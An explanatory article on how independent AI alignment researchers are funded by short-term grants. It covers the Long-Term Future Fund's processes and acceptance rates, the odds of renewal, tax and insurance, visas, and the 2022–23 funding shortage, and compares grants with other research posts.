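# Independent AI alignment researchers on short-term grants

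## How independent alignment research is paid for

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, including systems that may become more capable than the people overseeing them. Most alignment researchers work for an AI company, a university or a non-profit research group. Independent researchers have no employer or host institution and set their own agenda. Their income usually comes from a grant from a fund to them personally, which typically lasts six to twelve months with no promise of renewal. The arrangement looks precarious because researchers can lose their income and position at short notice, with little protection and few alternatives. How precarious it is in practice depends a good deal on how the grants work.

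Independent research positions exist partly because of the state of the field. John Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) makes a cheerful case for working independently. He wrote it at 29, about two years after his first grant. He argued that alignment has no agreed way of framing its problems, so it needs people who are not tied to the agendas of senior researchers and existing organisations. He also made clear that independent researchers are self-employed, and that nobody else decides what they should work on or whether it is worth doing.

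Other people work independently only while they are between positions. Adam Shimi finished a PhD in distributed computing in 2020 and wanted a job at an organisation, but jobs were hard to find during the pandemic. He got $60,000 for a year of independent alignment research while he looked, according to *May 2021* (2021), one of the Long-Term Future Fund's regular reports on its grants. Wentworth planned to be self-employed, whereas Shimi needed funding to last until he found a job. Jeremy Gillen got $40,000 in October 2022 to spend six months continuing work he had begun at MATS, a programme that pairs early-career alignment researchers with mentors, according to a later report, *April 2023*, by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023).

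### The Long-Term Future Fund

All three drew on the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), for years the best-known source of this kind of money. It used donors' money to try to improve humanity's long-run prospects by reducing the risk of global catastrophe, which in its later years mostly meant risk from AI. It belonged to EA Funds, a grantmaking body within effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The LTFF closed in 2026, when its managers stepped back to do other work, as they explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026).

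The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) paid individuals partly because it was willing to make small grants. Open Philanthropy, the large philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, tended to make AI safety grants in the high hundreds of thousands or low millions of dollars, according to the LTFF's *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*. A request for $40,000 to live on for six months was too small for that, and the LTFF was sometimes the only place such a person could apply. The LTFF had an interest in making this case, but Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund while employed at Open Philanthropy, gave much the same account in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). She wrote that the LTFF was among the first to make small grants to individuals and was the only funder that would consider anything at any time.

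Funding individuals was also difficult because the funder had to judge each person directly, whereas a foundation that funds an organisation can leave it to choose and supervise its staff. For these judgments, the LTFF relied on part-time managers who spent most of their week doing the kind of work they were funding. They could read a technical proposal, and they often knew the applicant's writing or someone who had worked with the applicant. This closeness put off one former manager, who wrote in reply to Bergal that the money moved mainly within existing social circles and with rather little supervision. Grants to individuals were also legally awkward for a charity, and the managers said the unusual ones took a disproportionate amount of time.

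The managers practised what philanthropists call hits-based giving. A funder backs work that may well fail, provided that success would be valuable enough, and expects a few large successes to justify the rest. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, whose managing director, Caleb Parikh, also headed the LTFF, describes this approach in *Our grantmaking process*. *Our grantmaking process* compares the method to venture capital, except that a bad grant can do active harm, for example by speeding up AI development, while a failed startup loses only the investor's stake. The managers therefore try to screen out harmful grants. Their favourite example of a hit is Robert Miles, who makes explanatory videos about AI safety. Other funders were sceptical of anything outside papers and dense blog posts, and the LTFF made its first grant to him partly to find out whether video could work.

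A fund with hundreds of grants can absorb the failure of most of them, which makes it possible for an unproven person with an odd idea to get a first grant. This approach is less comforting once researchers depend on it, because each is usually living on a single grant.

### One grant from application to renewal

In the spring of 2021, the LTFF awarded Wentworth $35,000 to test what he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. This is roughly the idea that the concepts people use correspond to such natural features of the world that a trained AI model would probably arrive at similar concepts.

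Writing an application took him about a day. EA Funds, in *Get funding for your high-impact project*, advertised a form that took less than an hour, for grants of anything from $1,000 to $500,000. Taken alone, though, the day is a misleading figure. Wentworth passes on a rough model from Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's managers, of what it takes to convince the fund, and there are three routes:

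- an application which by itself makes clear that the applicant understands the alignment problem and has a real strategy;
- a reference from someone the managers know and trust;
- visible work online, such as posts and comments, that shows the same understanding.

Few people manage the first. Wentworth thinks this is because they write as if to an academic committee, when Habryka would rather have had an email explaining the plan. Newcomers seldom have the second, so Wentworth steers them to the third and tells them to publish their strategy, the intuitions behind it and many examples. They usually have to do this work unpaid, before they get a grant. Wentworth left his job as a data scientist in late 2018 and received his first grant in late 2019. He guessed that someone with his background who knew where they were heading could do it in a few months, but they would still need enough money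 to keep working during that time. EA Funds occasionally helped at this stage. *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds* mentions grants made only to give someone a few weeks to work out a proposal.

Then the managers judged the application. At the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, one manager acts as principal investigator, writes an assessment and scores the proposal from -5 to +5. Colleagues may read the assessment and add scores of their own, and the grant goes through if the average clears a threshold, probably somewhere between 2.5 and 3. The LTFF's managers also scored applications, and four of the six gave Wentworth's the maximum. (One scored it lower and one did not score it.)

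Evan Hubinger, who wrote up the decision, relied on roughly the evidence that Habryka's model would predict. He cited earlier posts of Wentworth's that he admired, and the fact that two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-standing alignment group, thought well of him. Hubinger said he would have supported the grant even if the project had not excited him, because researchers who have shown they can do good work should get "a sort of tenure". An applicant without a reputation could still get a smaller grant. In the same round, Marc-Everin Carauleanu, whom the managers barely knew, received $2,491 to write about what the evolution of altruism might teach alignment researchers. Hubinger liked the idea and talked to him, and noted that such a small request had to meet a lower quality threshold.

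The fund's managers did this work alongside other jobs. Bergal estimated that they spent three to ten hours a week on it, at a time when EA Funds had one full-time employee. Wentworth reported that decisions took about a month, which is consistent with the fund's median response time of 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023. The mean over the fund's whole life was 54 days, because a few applicants waited a very long time. Applications had roughly quadrupled since 2020, only one manager looked closely at most of them, and Bergal advised anyone with a deadline to apply to other funders as well. In August 2025, after a pause in grantmaking, EA Funds announced in *Evaluation Process Update* that it was giving priority to registered charities and that everyone else, including individuals, should allow extra time.

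After a grant was approved, reviewers with some knowledge of charity law checked it, the grantee signed an agreement with an administrator, and the money was paid, though not always promptly. EA Funds' *Can I get tax advice from EV relating to my grant?* warned that tax authorities in many countries treat a grant that is someone's main income as self-employment earnings, and grantees were responsible for declaring it. The grant was not a salary, and the LTFF did not provide health insurance, an office or operational support.

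As a rule of thumb, managers set the stipend, the part of a grant that covers living costs, at about 70 per cent of what they estimated the person would earn for similar work in industry in the same place. Habryka also thought that self-employed people should be paid 20 to 40 per cent more than employees, to cover insurance, payroll taxes and administration. Unless the fund added this margin to the stipend, the effective discount would be more than 30 per cent. Someone who could earn $150,000 in industry would then get $105,000, worth about as much as a salaried job at $75,000 to $87,500.

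Actual grants varied widely. Arun Jose received $15,478 for four months of independent research and study, or about $3,900 a month. Alexander Turner's grant was $220,000 for a year's work on how trained systems come to have the values they do, or about $18,300 a month. The fund had approved Turner's grant but not yet paid it when Bergal and colleagues published their report. Wentworth fell between the two, expecting to make about $90,000 in 2021, or about $7,500 a month.

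Nobody supervised the work very closely. Habryka worried that some people would apply because of this, expecting to get by without much visible progress. Grant managers largely assessed progress when a researcher applied for another grant. When Tegan McCaslin, who studies AI forecasting and strategy, asked for a third grant in 2021, the manager who evaluated her request had read one report from her earlier grants and skimmed the draft of another. He had some doubts about whether working independently suited her, but he supported a further $80,401, primarily because of that output.

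In *December 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) list a second grant to Wentworth that year, of $50,000 for six months of general research. The LTFF recommended this grant but did not pay it. Such open-ended research might have gone beyond what a charity could fund, so the managers referred the grant to a private donor. Wentworth's two grants total $85,000, close to the income he expected, although the second probably ran into 2022.

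The researcher had top marks from four of the six managers, one of whom wanted to give him something like tenure, but he still had to make his case for funding twice within a year. The second time, he needed a donor from outside the fund. He does not seem to have minded. He called it an awesome job, and he was writing when the LTFF complained of having too few good projects to fund. Some grants were longer. In April 2023, Vanessa Kosoy received $100,000 to cover half her stipend for two years, with MIRI paying the other half.

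### Where individuals apply now

EA Funds has replaced the LTFF with the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF), which has a new team, accepts applications at any time and can make small grants to individuals. Most of the LTFF's outstanding applications went to a platform that Habryka launched in 2026 and described in *Lightcone Commons* (2026). Applicants fill in one form with four required sections, and several funders consider it together. When an individual applies, the platform's staff decide whether the work counts as charitable. If it does, they provide fiscal sponsorship, in which a registered charity receives and administers the money on the person's behalf.

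The timetable is slower than the one Wentworth knew. Applications for the first round closed on August 23, 2026. Someone who applied a day late could expect an answer around January 23, 2027, and the money up to a month after that, a wait of up to six months for a grant that might last six months. Habryka has said he will probably move to monthly rounds in early 2027. He also wants most successful applicants to get at least part of their money within a week or two, from people whom funders have authorised to make grants on their own.

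The Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* is also open to individuals. Grants usually range from $10,000 to more than $300,000, with decisions within about eight weeks of each deadline. The institute may pay for longer or more expensive projects in instalments. Coefficient Giving offers career development and transition funding, which its *Apply for Funding* page describes as covering graduate study, professional training and self-study. This funding suits people entering the field better than those several years into their own research agenda.

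Smaller sums come through grantmaking.ai, a public platform where applicants post projects for donors to review. It held a $1 million round in the summer of 2026, with grants of $5,000 to $50,000. According to Matt Brooks's *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026), applicants needed no legal entity but would have to post brief public updates every quarter. One reader, who volunteered in AI safety alongside a full-time job, replied that $5,000 was no use to him because he would leave his job only if he knew he would have enough money to live on. Brooks suggested that he work out the least he would need to quit, perhaps $30,000 for six months, and ask for that or nothing.

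## Whether other research posts are more secure

Whether independent researchers have the least secure arrangement in alignment depends on what everyone else has. Postdocs' contracts run out too, and a small nonprofit can lose its funding and close. The case for the claim has five premises:

1. The income ends on a date fixed in advance.
2. Nobody promises to renew it.
3. Few funders pay individuals, so a funder that refuses is hard to replace.
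4. There is no employer to provide notice, sick pay, health insurance or unemployment cover.
5. There is no institution to vouch for the researcher or sponsor a visa.

All five are broadly true of independent researchers. Several are also true of PhD students, postdocs, employees of small AI safety nonprofits and fellows on programmes lasting a few months. Independent researchers differ most clearly from employees of AI companies.

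Published terms from 2025 and 2026 allow a comparison with other research posts. The University of California (2026) has a detailed contract with its postdocs' union, which runs until September 2027. The National Institutes of Health's *Ruth L. Kirschstein National Research Service Award (NRSA) Stipends, Tuition/Fees* (2026) lists US stipends for PhD students and postdocs. The NIH funds biomedical research, so its scale is only a rough guide to what a computer science department pays. In Britain, *Guidance for training grant holders* sets a minimum stipend for PhD students supported by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder.

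The short fellowship MATS has published its terms for winter 2027, and the AI company Anthropic has published terms for its own short fellowship and for its permanent staff. *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?*, a 2025 online discussion, includes the budget of Apart Research, a small nonprofit that runs hackathons and a research lab.

| Position | How long the money lasts | Pay | Insurance and notice | Visa |
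|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher | Usually 6 to 12 months | Varies from grant to grant | Researchers buy their own insurance | No sponsor |
| PhD student | Up to 5 years from NIH | $29,364 a year from NIH; at least £21,805 from UKRI | NIH allowance covers health insurance | Usually a student visa through the university |
| Postdoc | At the University of California, at least 2 years at first, then at least 1 | $63,480 in the first year from NIH | Health and disability insurance, 30 days' notice | Usually through the university |
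| Employee of a small safety nonprofit | As long as the nonprofit has money | About $86,400 a head in Apart Research's budget | Depends on the employer | Depends on the employer |
| Fellow on a short programme | 12 weeks at MATS, 4 months at Anthropic | $6,400 a month plus housing at MATS; $3,850 a week at Anthropic | Anthropic's benefits vary by country | MATS supports visas; Anthropic does not sponsor fellows |
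| Employee of an AI company | No fixed end | Salary depends on the role | Anthropic offers benefits and parental leave | Anthropic sponsors visas, though not for every role |

Only independent researchers fit all five premises. Fellows come close if their fellowships aren't extended, and postdocs differ from independent researchers less than they seem to.

### How long the money lasts

Most junior research posts have an end date, so the first premise does little to distinguish independent researchers from other junior researchers. The University of California appoints new postdocs for at least two years, but it can release them at their first anniversary with 30 days' notice. A new postdoc can therefore count on about a year, much like someone with one of the longer independent grants. The university's *Article 11 Layoff* (2024) also allows it to lay postdocs off early if their post loses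 its funding, with 30 days' notice or pay in place of notice.

In the middle of a grant, an independent researcher can be more secure than someone in another research post, because nobody can lay them off if the funder has already paid the whole sum. One US grantee who took part in *Grantees: how do you structure your finances and career?*, a 2022 online discussion, had once received 26 months of pay in a single calendar year.

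Postdocs risk losing their posts mainly when their appointments end. The University of California has no duty to reappoint a postdoc, but if it does, the new appointment must normally last at least a year, up to a total of five years as a postdoc, whereas a grantee's renewal may last only six months.

PhD students have the longest fixed terms. NIH supports a student for up to five years. The Vitalik Buterin fellowship, for research on existential risks from AI, also provides up to five years of support, with a stipend of up to $40,000 a year, according to Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*. The Future of Life Institute runs that fellowship and also ran the *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*, which paid $80,000 a year. New applicants cannot rely on the Buterin fellowship, because the institute accepted no fellowship applications in autumn 2026 and gave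 no date for resuming.

Short fellowships end sooner than almost any independent grant, which is a fair objection to the claim that other research posts are more secure. The objection is weaker when fellowships are extended. For its ten-week programme in autumn 2026, MATS reported that over 80 per cent of fellows get a further 6 to 12 months, at $7,680 a month. With an extension, the fellowship lasts roughly eight to fourteen months and includes continued mentoring. Anthropic may also extend its fellowships, but it doesn't guarantee fellows a job. Its more recent figures show that over 35 per cent of past fellows went on to work there full-time, while the rest had to find something else after about four months.

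### What repeated renewals do to the odds

Someone who wants to spend two years on six-month grants needs three renewals. If each has an 80 per cent chance of success, and one result does not affect the next, the chance of having no gap in funding is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance, it is 12.5 per cent. Twelve-month grants require only one renewal, so the chances are 80 and 50 per cent.

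A researcher with an 80 per cent chance at each renewal will receive five grants in a row on average, counting the first. That provides two and a half years of work on six-month grants and five years on twelve-month ones. Two years of work requires three renewals on six-month grants but only one on twelve-month grants, so each six-month renewal would need a chance of about 93 per cent to give the same security as one twelve-month renewal at 80 per cent.

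These percentages are illustrative. Funds have published acceptance rates for all applicants, but these don't show how often grants are renewed, because someone asking for a second grant has already satisfied the fund once and has work to show for it. The US grantee with the 26 months of pay argued in 2022 that getting a grant one year is strong evidence that you can get one the next, when you will have more experience and better contacts. That person had always received renewals well before the previous grant ran out, but noted that this was a sample of one.

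Another participant thought the argument was overstated for first grants. A funder may reasonably pay someone to test whether they suit the work even if there is only a 20 per cent chance that they will be very good at it. This follows from the hits-based approach that the LTFF took. A fund that makes first grants as tests should expect to turn many of those people down the second time, so its renewal rate after a first grant might be well below 80 per cent without anything having gone wrong. The same participant urged people on three-month or one-year grants not to consider them as secure as a normal job unless the funder had explicitly said they were.

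The assumption that renewals are independent is also too simple, for two reasons. One is that researchers differ. Suppose half of them have a 95 per cent chance at each renewal and the other half have 65 per cent. The average is still 80 per cent, but 57 per cent of the group would get through three renewals, because most of the stronger half would succeed each time. A researcher with a good record may therefore have better odds than the average suggests.

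The other is that a fund can run short of money, which hurts everyone who applies at the time. The grantee who expected easy renewals had considered this possibility but thought it unlikely in the near future. At the end of that year, the LTFF raised the quality threshold for funding because less money was available, as Zhang, Parikh and colleagues recorded in the fund's report on its grants from May 2023 to March 2024.

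Some researchers do have their grants renewed repeatedly. The same report describes Logan Smith, whom the LTFF had supported for two years with $40,000 every six months. That is a first grant and three renewals, which has a 51 per cent chance of happening if each renewal has an 80 per cent chance.

### Who else would pay

An independent researcher whose funder says no has few other options, but small nonprofits often depend on the same donors. In 2025 Apart Research tried to raise $954,800, enough to keep eight staff and their programmes going for about a year, and warned that it might otherwise have to disband the team. The LTFF had just turned it down. According to Apart's reply in the discussion of its appeal, its application was the second highest-rated of those one LTFF manager had handled, but the fund could not afford a grant of that size. Apart had done better than it promised with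 its previous LTFF grant and had been confident of another. One lesson it listed was to rely less on past results when predicting funders' decisions.

Other organisations had similar trouble. Arkose, which encouraged experienced machine-learning professionals to move into AI safety, closed in 2025 after applying to all the major funders of such work and several minor ones. The funders gave it little feedback, and often none. The Center for AI Policy lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws. When its money ran low, its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, announced that it would have to shut down unless it found more within 30 days, which gave employees about as much warning as a postdoc gets.

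Good work doesn't protect a researcher whose employer fails. An excellent researcher at a failing nonprofit loses their job along with everyone else, and may then have to compete with several former colleagues for the same kind of work. Independent researchers at least have their applications judged on their own record.

Still, organisations have more funders to ask. Open Philanthropy, probably the largest funder of AI safety in 2023, mostly funded organisations, and its median AI safety grant was about $257,000, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. That is lower than the LTFF's description of those grants suggests, but over six times what Smith received for half a year. Apart also reported that it could get money for specific research projects fairly easily, from AI companies and foundations among others, but struggled to pay for its general work of bringing people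 into the field. Some nonprofits have done very well. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes a research group that started in 2022. Its staff are in a much better position than Apart's were, so the risk of working for a nonprofit depends heavily on which one it is.

In 2026, individuals can apply to the successor to the LTFF. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000, and the fund mainly supports early-stage work, such as starting a new project. An independent researcher applying for the first time fits this description well. Someone in their third year on the same agenda may find it harder to present the work as early-stage, although the fund's description doesn't rule out renewals.

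### Tax, insurance and sick pay

In the US, a grantee is usually a self-employed contractor for tax purposes. Employees and their employers each pay 7.65 per cent of wages towards Social Security, the federal pension scheme, and Medicare, the health scheme for older people. Self-employed people pay both shares. A grantee with a $50,000 grant and no deductible expenses owes about $7,100 for this, against about $3,800 for an employee on the same amount, and both also owe income tax. The grantee with the 26 months of pay found grant income considerably worse than the same amount in salary, even after a tax deduction for business income and before counting the benefits that employers provide.

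Another participant in the 2022 discussion thought this was the wrong comparison. An employer who pays a $50,000 salary may spend $75,000 or more in total, including its share of tax and benefits. A funder could give the researcher that larger sum, and the researcher could skip any insurance they did not need. This works only if the funder adds the extra money, which the LTFF's 70 per cent rule did not guarantee.

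Irregular payments can also cause tax problems. Someone who receives more than two years' pay at once may face a very large tax bill if it all counts as that year's income. The grantee avoided this by using accrual accounting, which assigns income to the period when it was earned.

According to a US grantmaker's help page, *Do I have to pay taxes on grant funds I receive?*, a stipend paid directly to an individual is taxable, but a grant to a charity with US 501(c)(3) status is not, including when the charity acts as a fiscal sponsor. The researcher still owes tax on any wages the sponsor pays, although using the sponsor's payroll can reduce the researcher's administrative work.

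Payments across borders add more paperwork. In *W-8BEN forms as a blocker to accessing grant funding*, Kyle asked other grantees for help with the form that US payers require from foreigners. One, who lived in Ireland and had a self-study grant, replied that the US would withhold 30 per cent without the form. If a researcher comes to the US on a student or exchange visa, the Wenner-Gren Foundation, a grantmaker, must usually withhold 14 per cent of the part of the grant that covers activities there. Tax treaties and special rules can reduce these amounts, but the researcher has to find out which apply.

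One person in the UK who had received three grants from another EA Funds programme described filing their own taxes as a self-employed contractor. Such grantees pay income tax and National Insurance, the UK's social security contribution, on what remains after allowable expenses. They pay National Insurance at a lower rate than employees do, but they cannot claim statutory sick pay. EA Funds advised that many countries do not require recipients to declare a grant that pays only for project costs or university tuition. It also let applicants budget for a tax adviser.

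A PhD student on a UKRI stipend avoids most of this. The stipend is tax-free, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI increases minimum stipends for PhD students*, and for 2026–27 it is at least £23,805 in London and £21,805 elsewhere. A self-employed researcher in England would need to earn about £25,000 before tax to keep £21,805. Independent researchers may still earn more. When Wentworth wrote *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, he told postgraduates and adjunct professors who could do good alignment research that they could probably make more money independently.

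Employees have a clearer advantage in insurance, especially in the US. University of California postdocs pay 2 or 4 per cent of their health insurance premium, depending on the plan, and the university pays for their life and short-term disability insurance. NIH provides an allowance of up to $4,750 a year for a PhD student and $12,400 for a postdoc, which covers health insurance and other costs. Independent researchers have to arrange their own insurance. The US grantee in the 2022 discussion bought a health plan through the public insurance marketplace and paid separately for disability insurance and retirement savings. In the UK, the National Health Service makes private health insurance much less important.

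Illness is harder to insure against, because it also uses up research time. UKRI has extended its students' paid sick leave from 13 weeks to 28, according to the higher education site Wonkhe, and postdocs at the University of California also have paid sick leave, as UAW 5810's *Your Rights as a Postdoc at UC* explains. An independent researcher who falls ill may still have the grant money, but two months of illness takes up a third of a six-month grant, and they may have to apply for renewal with much less to show. If they then lose their income, they cannot normally claim US unemployment insurance, because it covers employees but not contractors.

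### References and visas

Alignment funders care less than most academic funders about whether an institution can vouch for a researcher. They accept a trusted reference or good public writing instead, though neither helps much with immigration.

In *Can independent researchers get a sponsored visa for the US*, a Canadian alignment researcher described trying to settle in the US or UK for several years. The special visas for Canadians that the researcher had found all required a job, except for a two-year UK visa. They would need a job to stay in the UK after that, so moving there seemed risky. Someone suggested asking a university to sponsor the visa while the researcher kept their own funding, but nobody in the discussion could name an organisation that did this for independent researchers. The researcher was happy to stay in Canada and collaborate remotely, so the visa problem restricted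 where they could live but didn't end their research.

Short fellowships do not reliably solve this problem. MATS pays for a J-1, a US visa for exchange visitors, for fellows who need one, but Anthropic requires its fellows to have work permission already or get it themselves. In Manifund's *Visa fee support for Australian researcher to join a fellowship with Anthropic*, a machine-learning researcher with papers at major conferences needed about $4,000 for UK visa costs. Anthropic could not sponsor the visa because the fellowship did not count as employment. More than half of the money was for the UK's health surcharge on migrants.

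Permanent staff at Anthropic get much more help, including an immigration lawyer. But a sponsored work visa usually ties the right to stay in the country to the job, so a foreign employee who loses the job may also have to leave the country. An independent researcher working in their own country does not face this risk.

### Leaving a career and going back

Machine-learning skills are in demand outside alignment, which is probably the best reason to doubt that independent researchers are badly off. The US grantee in the 2022 discussion thought marketable skills were the only real job security anyone had, since startups fail and large firms lay people off. Another participant, a parent of two who had always been an employee, had been afraid to live on grants until they considered how often recruiters and former employers contacted them. They were over 90 per cent sure they could find a full-time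 job within a week or two of a grant running out, but recognised that many potential grantees could not find one so quickly.

Taking a job outside the field, such as consulting, when a grant runs out protects an alignment researcher's income but may end their research. Joining an AI company is a common alternative, but some academic funding makes it expensive. Buterin fellows promise to donate half their gross pay to charity if they join a company such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI within two years of finishing.

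Going back to an earlier career can be difficult too. In 2021 an independent researcher with a year or two of funding argued that paying for single projects ignores what people lose by leaving a career. This kind of funding suits someone who can stop their usual work for a year, do a project and then return. But people probably need at least a year of study before they are good enough to do the project, and two years away may leave them with almost no prospects in their old field. The researcher said that a first grant was fairly easy to get, but that there was no plan for supporting people for longer outside the large labs. Getting a new grant every year for a decade might not be possible, and would be stressful even if it were.

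The argument is strongest for people who would find it hard to return to their old career after a gap, such as academics who need a steady record of publications. It is weaker for a machine-learning engineer, who might return with more relevant experience.

The LTFF's managers gave Gabriel Mukobi $40,680 towards nine months of tuition for a master's in computer science at Stanford, where he planned to do technical research that would help with AI governance. They compared him with MATS graduates near the threshold for funding, and thought he was better than the typical MATS graduate at coming up with strategic directions and motivating himself, both of which independent work demands. Even so, part of the case for the grant was that a master's carried less downside risk and fewer personal drawbacks than independent research. Zhang and colleagues explain that universities tend to offer more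 social support and mental health safeguards, particularly to master's students rather than PhD students. Mukobi already knew Stanford, and the degree would be useful if he wanted to do a PhD or work in policy.

The managers regularly funded independent research, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its disadvantages. But they were relying on general impressions, and they had some doubts about the value of paying for master's degrees and about how much alignment mentoring Mukobi would get. He finished early, did not need the whole grant and got into four of the six PhD programmes he applied to, though he might have done well independently too.

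People without any funding are worse off than all of these. In Manifund's *Cash runway while I go through interviews/wait for OpenPhil's grant decision*, an aspiring AI safety researcher asked for about $4,000, of which $3,000 was to live on for two months and $1,000 was for unexpected difficulties. The applicant had lined up a mentor and completed technical training exercises, but had no income while waiting. An established grantee can end up in much the same position if a renewal takes too long and their savings run out.

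## What grant records show about money for individuals, 2020 to 2026

Whether an independent researcher gets another grant depends partly on their work and partly on how much money the fund has when they apply. The best evidence on funding comes from the LTFF, which made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million between 2017 and 2026, according to EA Funds. These totals include grants to organisations, such as the $316,000 that Bergal and colleagues recorded for MATS in June 2022. But the LTFF's median AI safety grant was $25,000, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, so individuals and very small projects probably received most of the grants but a smaller share of the money.

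### Acceptance rates at the LTFF

In 2020 the fund had about five part-time managers, considered applications in three rounds a year and funded 34 of the 211 it received. Asya Bergal became chair in February 2021 and let people apply at any time. Applications and spending then grew severalfold until the fund ran short of money.

| Period | Applications | Grants | Acceptance rate | Value of grants |
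|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | 16.1% | About $1.3 million |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30.0% | About $9.1 million |
| January 2022 to April 2023 (16 months) | About 874, if the rate is based on grants paid | 327 paid | 37.4% | $12.16 million paid |
| May 2023 to March 2024 (11 months) | 825 | 159 accepted, 141 paid | 19.3% | $5.36 million paid |

The rates in the first two rows are simple divisions. The other two come from payout reports by Bergal and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues. Both include desk rejections, applications that managers turned down without a full evaluation. The second and third rows cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count many grants twice.

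Applicants' chances of success probably fell by less than the half that the drop from 37.4 to 19.3 per cent suggests. If 327 grants were 37.4 per cent of the total, the fund considered about 874 applications in 16 months. But Bergal and colleagues reported an average of 69 applications a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023, or nearly 1,200 in all. The 37.4 per cent figure seems to leave some out, perhaps because applicants withdrew them or managers had not yet decided. Dividing 327 by 1,200 gives about 27 per cent, much closer to the 30 per cent for the year to March 2023. The later rate of 19.3 per cent also includes 18 grants that the fund had accepted but not paid, and without them it is 17 per cent. The chance of success therefore fell by a little over a third, whether the comparison is 27 with 17 per cent or 30 with 19.3 per cent.

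Counting grants avoids the question of what to divide by. The fund paid about 20 grants a month in the earlier period and 13 a month in the later one, and its monthly spending fell from about $760,000 to $490,000. The average grant hardly changed, at about $37,000 and then $38,000. So the fund seems to have coped mainly by paying fewer applicants, while those it did pay got about as much as before. (A change in the mix of individuals and organisations could hide some cuts.)

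A shortage of this kind is close to all or nothing for someone living on a grant. In 2023, a volunteer organiser suggested that the fund offer applicants a third of the requested money instead of rejecting them. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, replied that managers already adjusted budgets but did not want grantees to feel unable to refuse a deal they didn't want.

The rate for 2023–24 is close to the rate for 2020, so 2022 was the unusual year for the fund. People who got their first grant that year may have overestimated how easy it would be to get another. But the number of rejected applications rose from 177 in all of 2020 to 666 in the 11 months from May 2023. Similar rates also don't imply a similar funding bar (the quality an application needs to get money), because the applicants may have been stronger or weaker than in 2020.

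### How money ran short in 2022 and 2023

The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started in February 2022 and became one of the field's largest funders before FTX went bankrupt that November. The overview of AI safety funding estimates that the fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August. That is almost as much as the LTFF gave to all its causes in nine years. The estimate leaves out later grants, because recipients had to return many of them in the bankruptcy.

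Some of the people who had relied on FTX turned to the remaining funders. The Long-Term Future Fund received 35 applications a month in late 2021 and more than twice as many by early 2023. Most of that increase came before FTX collapsed, so the collapse explains only part of it.

Donations to the LTFF, by contrast, fell. Linchuan Zhang, an LTFF manager who posts as Linch, thought much of the decline was due to FTX's collapse, which had left other organisations with funding gaps for donors to fill (Linch, 2023). He also blamed the poor performance of technology shares and cryptocurrencies, which some of the fund's donors presumably held.

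The managers raised the funding bar at the end of 2022. When they applied the new bar to the scores they had given earlier that year, they found that 28 per cent of those grants would have failed, assuming they had scored consistently. A researcher in that group could have done what they promised and still found that the same proposal no longer met the bar.

In August 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) stopped giving the LTFF a guaranteed amount. For six months it would instead add $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. Open Philanthropy had provided 40 per cent of the fund's money in 2022, according to Linch, or about 45 per cent, according to Bergal and colleagues.

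Open Philanthropy, where Bergal also worked, wanted the separation so that it would have fewer ties that might damage its reputation. EA Funds wanted it so that small projects could disagree with the field's largest funder without worrying about their next grant. The separation made the LTFF's income much less certain in the short run, though it might have made independent researchers more secure in the long run, because two funders that decide separately are less likely to refuse the same person.

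According to Linch, the LTFF wanted $6.2 million for the next six months, made up of $1 million a month for grants and $200,000 towards the running costs of EA Funds. Based on past trends, individual donors would give about $700,000. Open Philanthropy would add $1.4 million, bringing the total to $2.1 million and leaving the fund $4.1 million short.

Because matching was capped, the fund could reach its target only if donors gave $2.7 million themselves, nearly four times what it expected them to give. Until the match reached that cap, the fund lost three dollars for every dollar donors held back. Its income therefore depended more than before on donors whose giving had just fallen.

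On July 3, 2023, the LTFF had $992,871 in reserve, about one month of its desired spending. The managers had put on hold roughly the bottom 40 per cent of the grants that cleared the current funding bar. Habryka thought the next $1.3 million in donations would pay for some of the best grants he had seen, partly because so many people finishing MATS had just applied to continue their research.

The worst of the shortage ended fairly quickly. By September 13 the fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with matching, and Linch no longer considered it very short of money for the next six months. The bar for grants peaked around then. Donors later used up the whole match, and by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote their report, the bar had returned to roughly its early 2023 level. Even so, the fund spent an average of $490,000 a month over those 11 months, only about half of what its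 managers thought they could spend well.

A few months of scarce funding can greatly affect someone on a short grant, regardless of the quality of their work. A researcher whose 12-month grant began in July 2022 needed a renewal in July 2023, when the fund was holding back grants it wanted to make. If the same grant had begun in January 2023, it would have ended just after donors had filled the match.

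### Why part-time managers fell behind

Five managers working three to ten hours a week each would have had about 4 to 12 hours for each application in 2020, and one to three in the year to March 2023. Those one to three hours also had to cover their other work for the fund. The calculation is rough because the number of managers changed often, but the limited time explains why usually only one of them looked closely at an application.

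Open applications made the work harder because managers had to track a separate deadline for each applicant, whereas fixed rounds had let them plan for a few busy weeks. Most managers had demanding jobs elsewhere, and nobody formally managed them. Work also piled up for Bergal, who assigned the applications, followed up on deadlines and gave a second opinion on most decisions. New managers needed more of her time than experienced ones, who kept leaving to concentrate on their other work. Replacements who understood technical alignment were especially hard to find because they generally wanted to do research.

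FTX's collapse also made decisions harder. Applicants whom the LTFF refused had fewer other funders to turn to, and at least one fund manager was busy with the aftermath of the bankruptcy.

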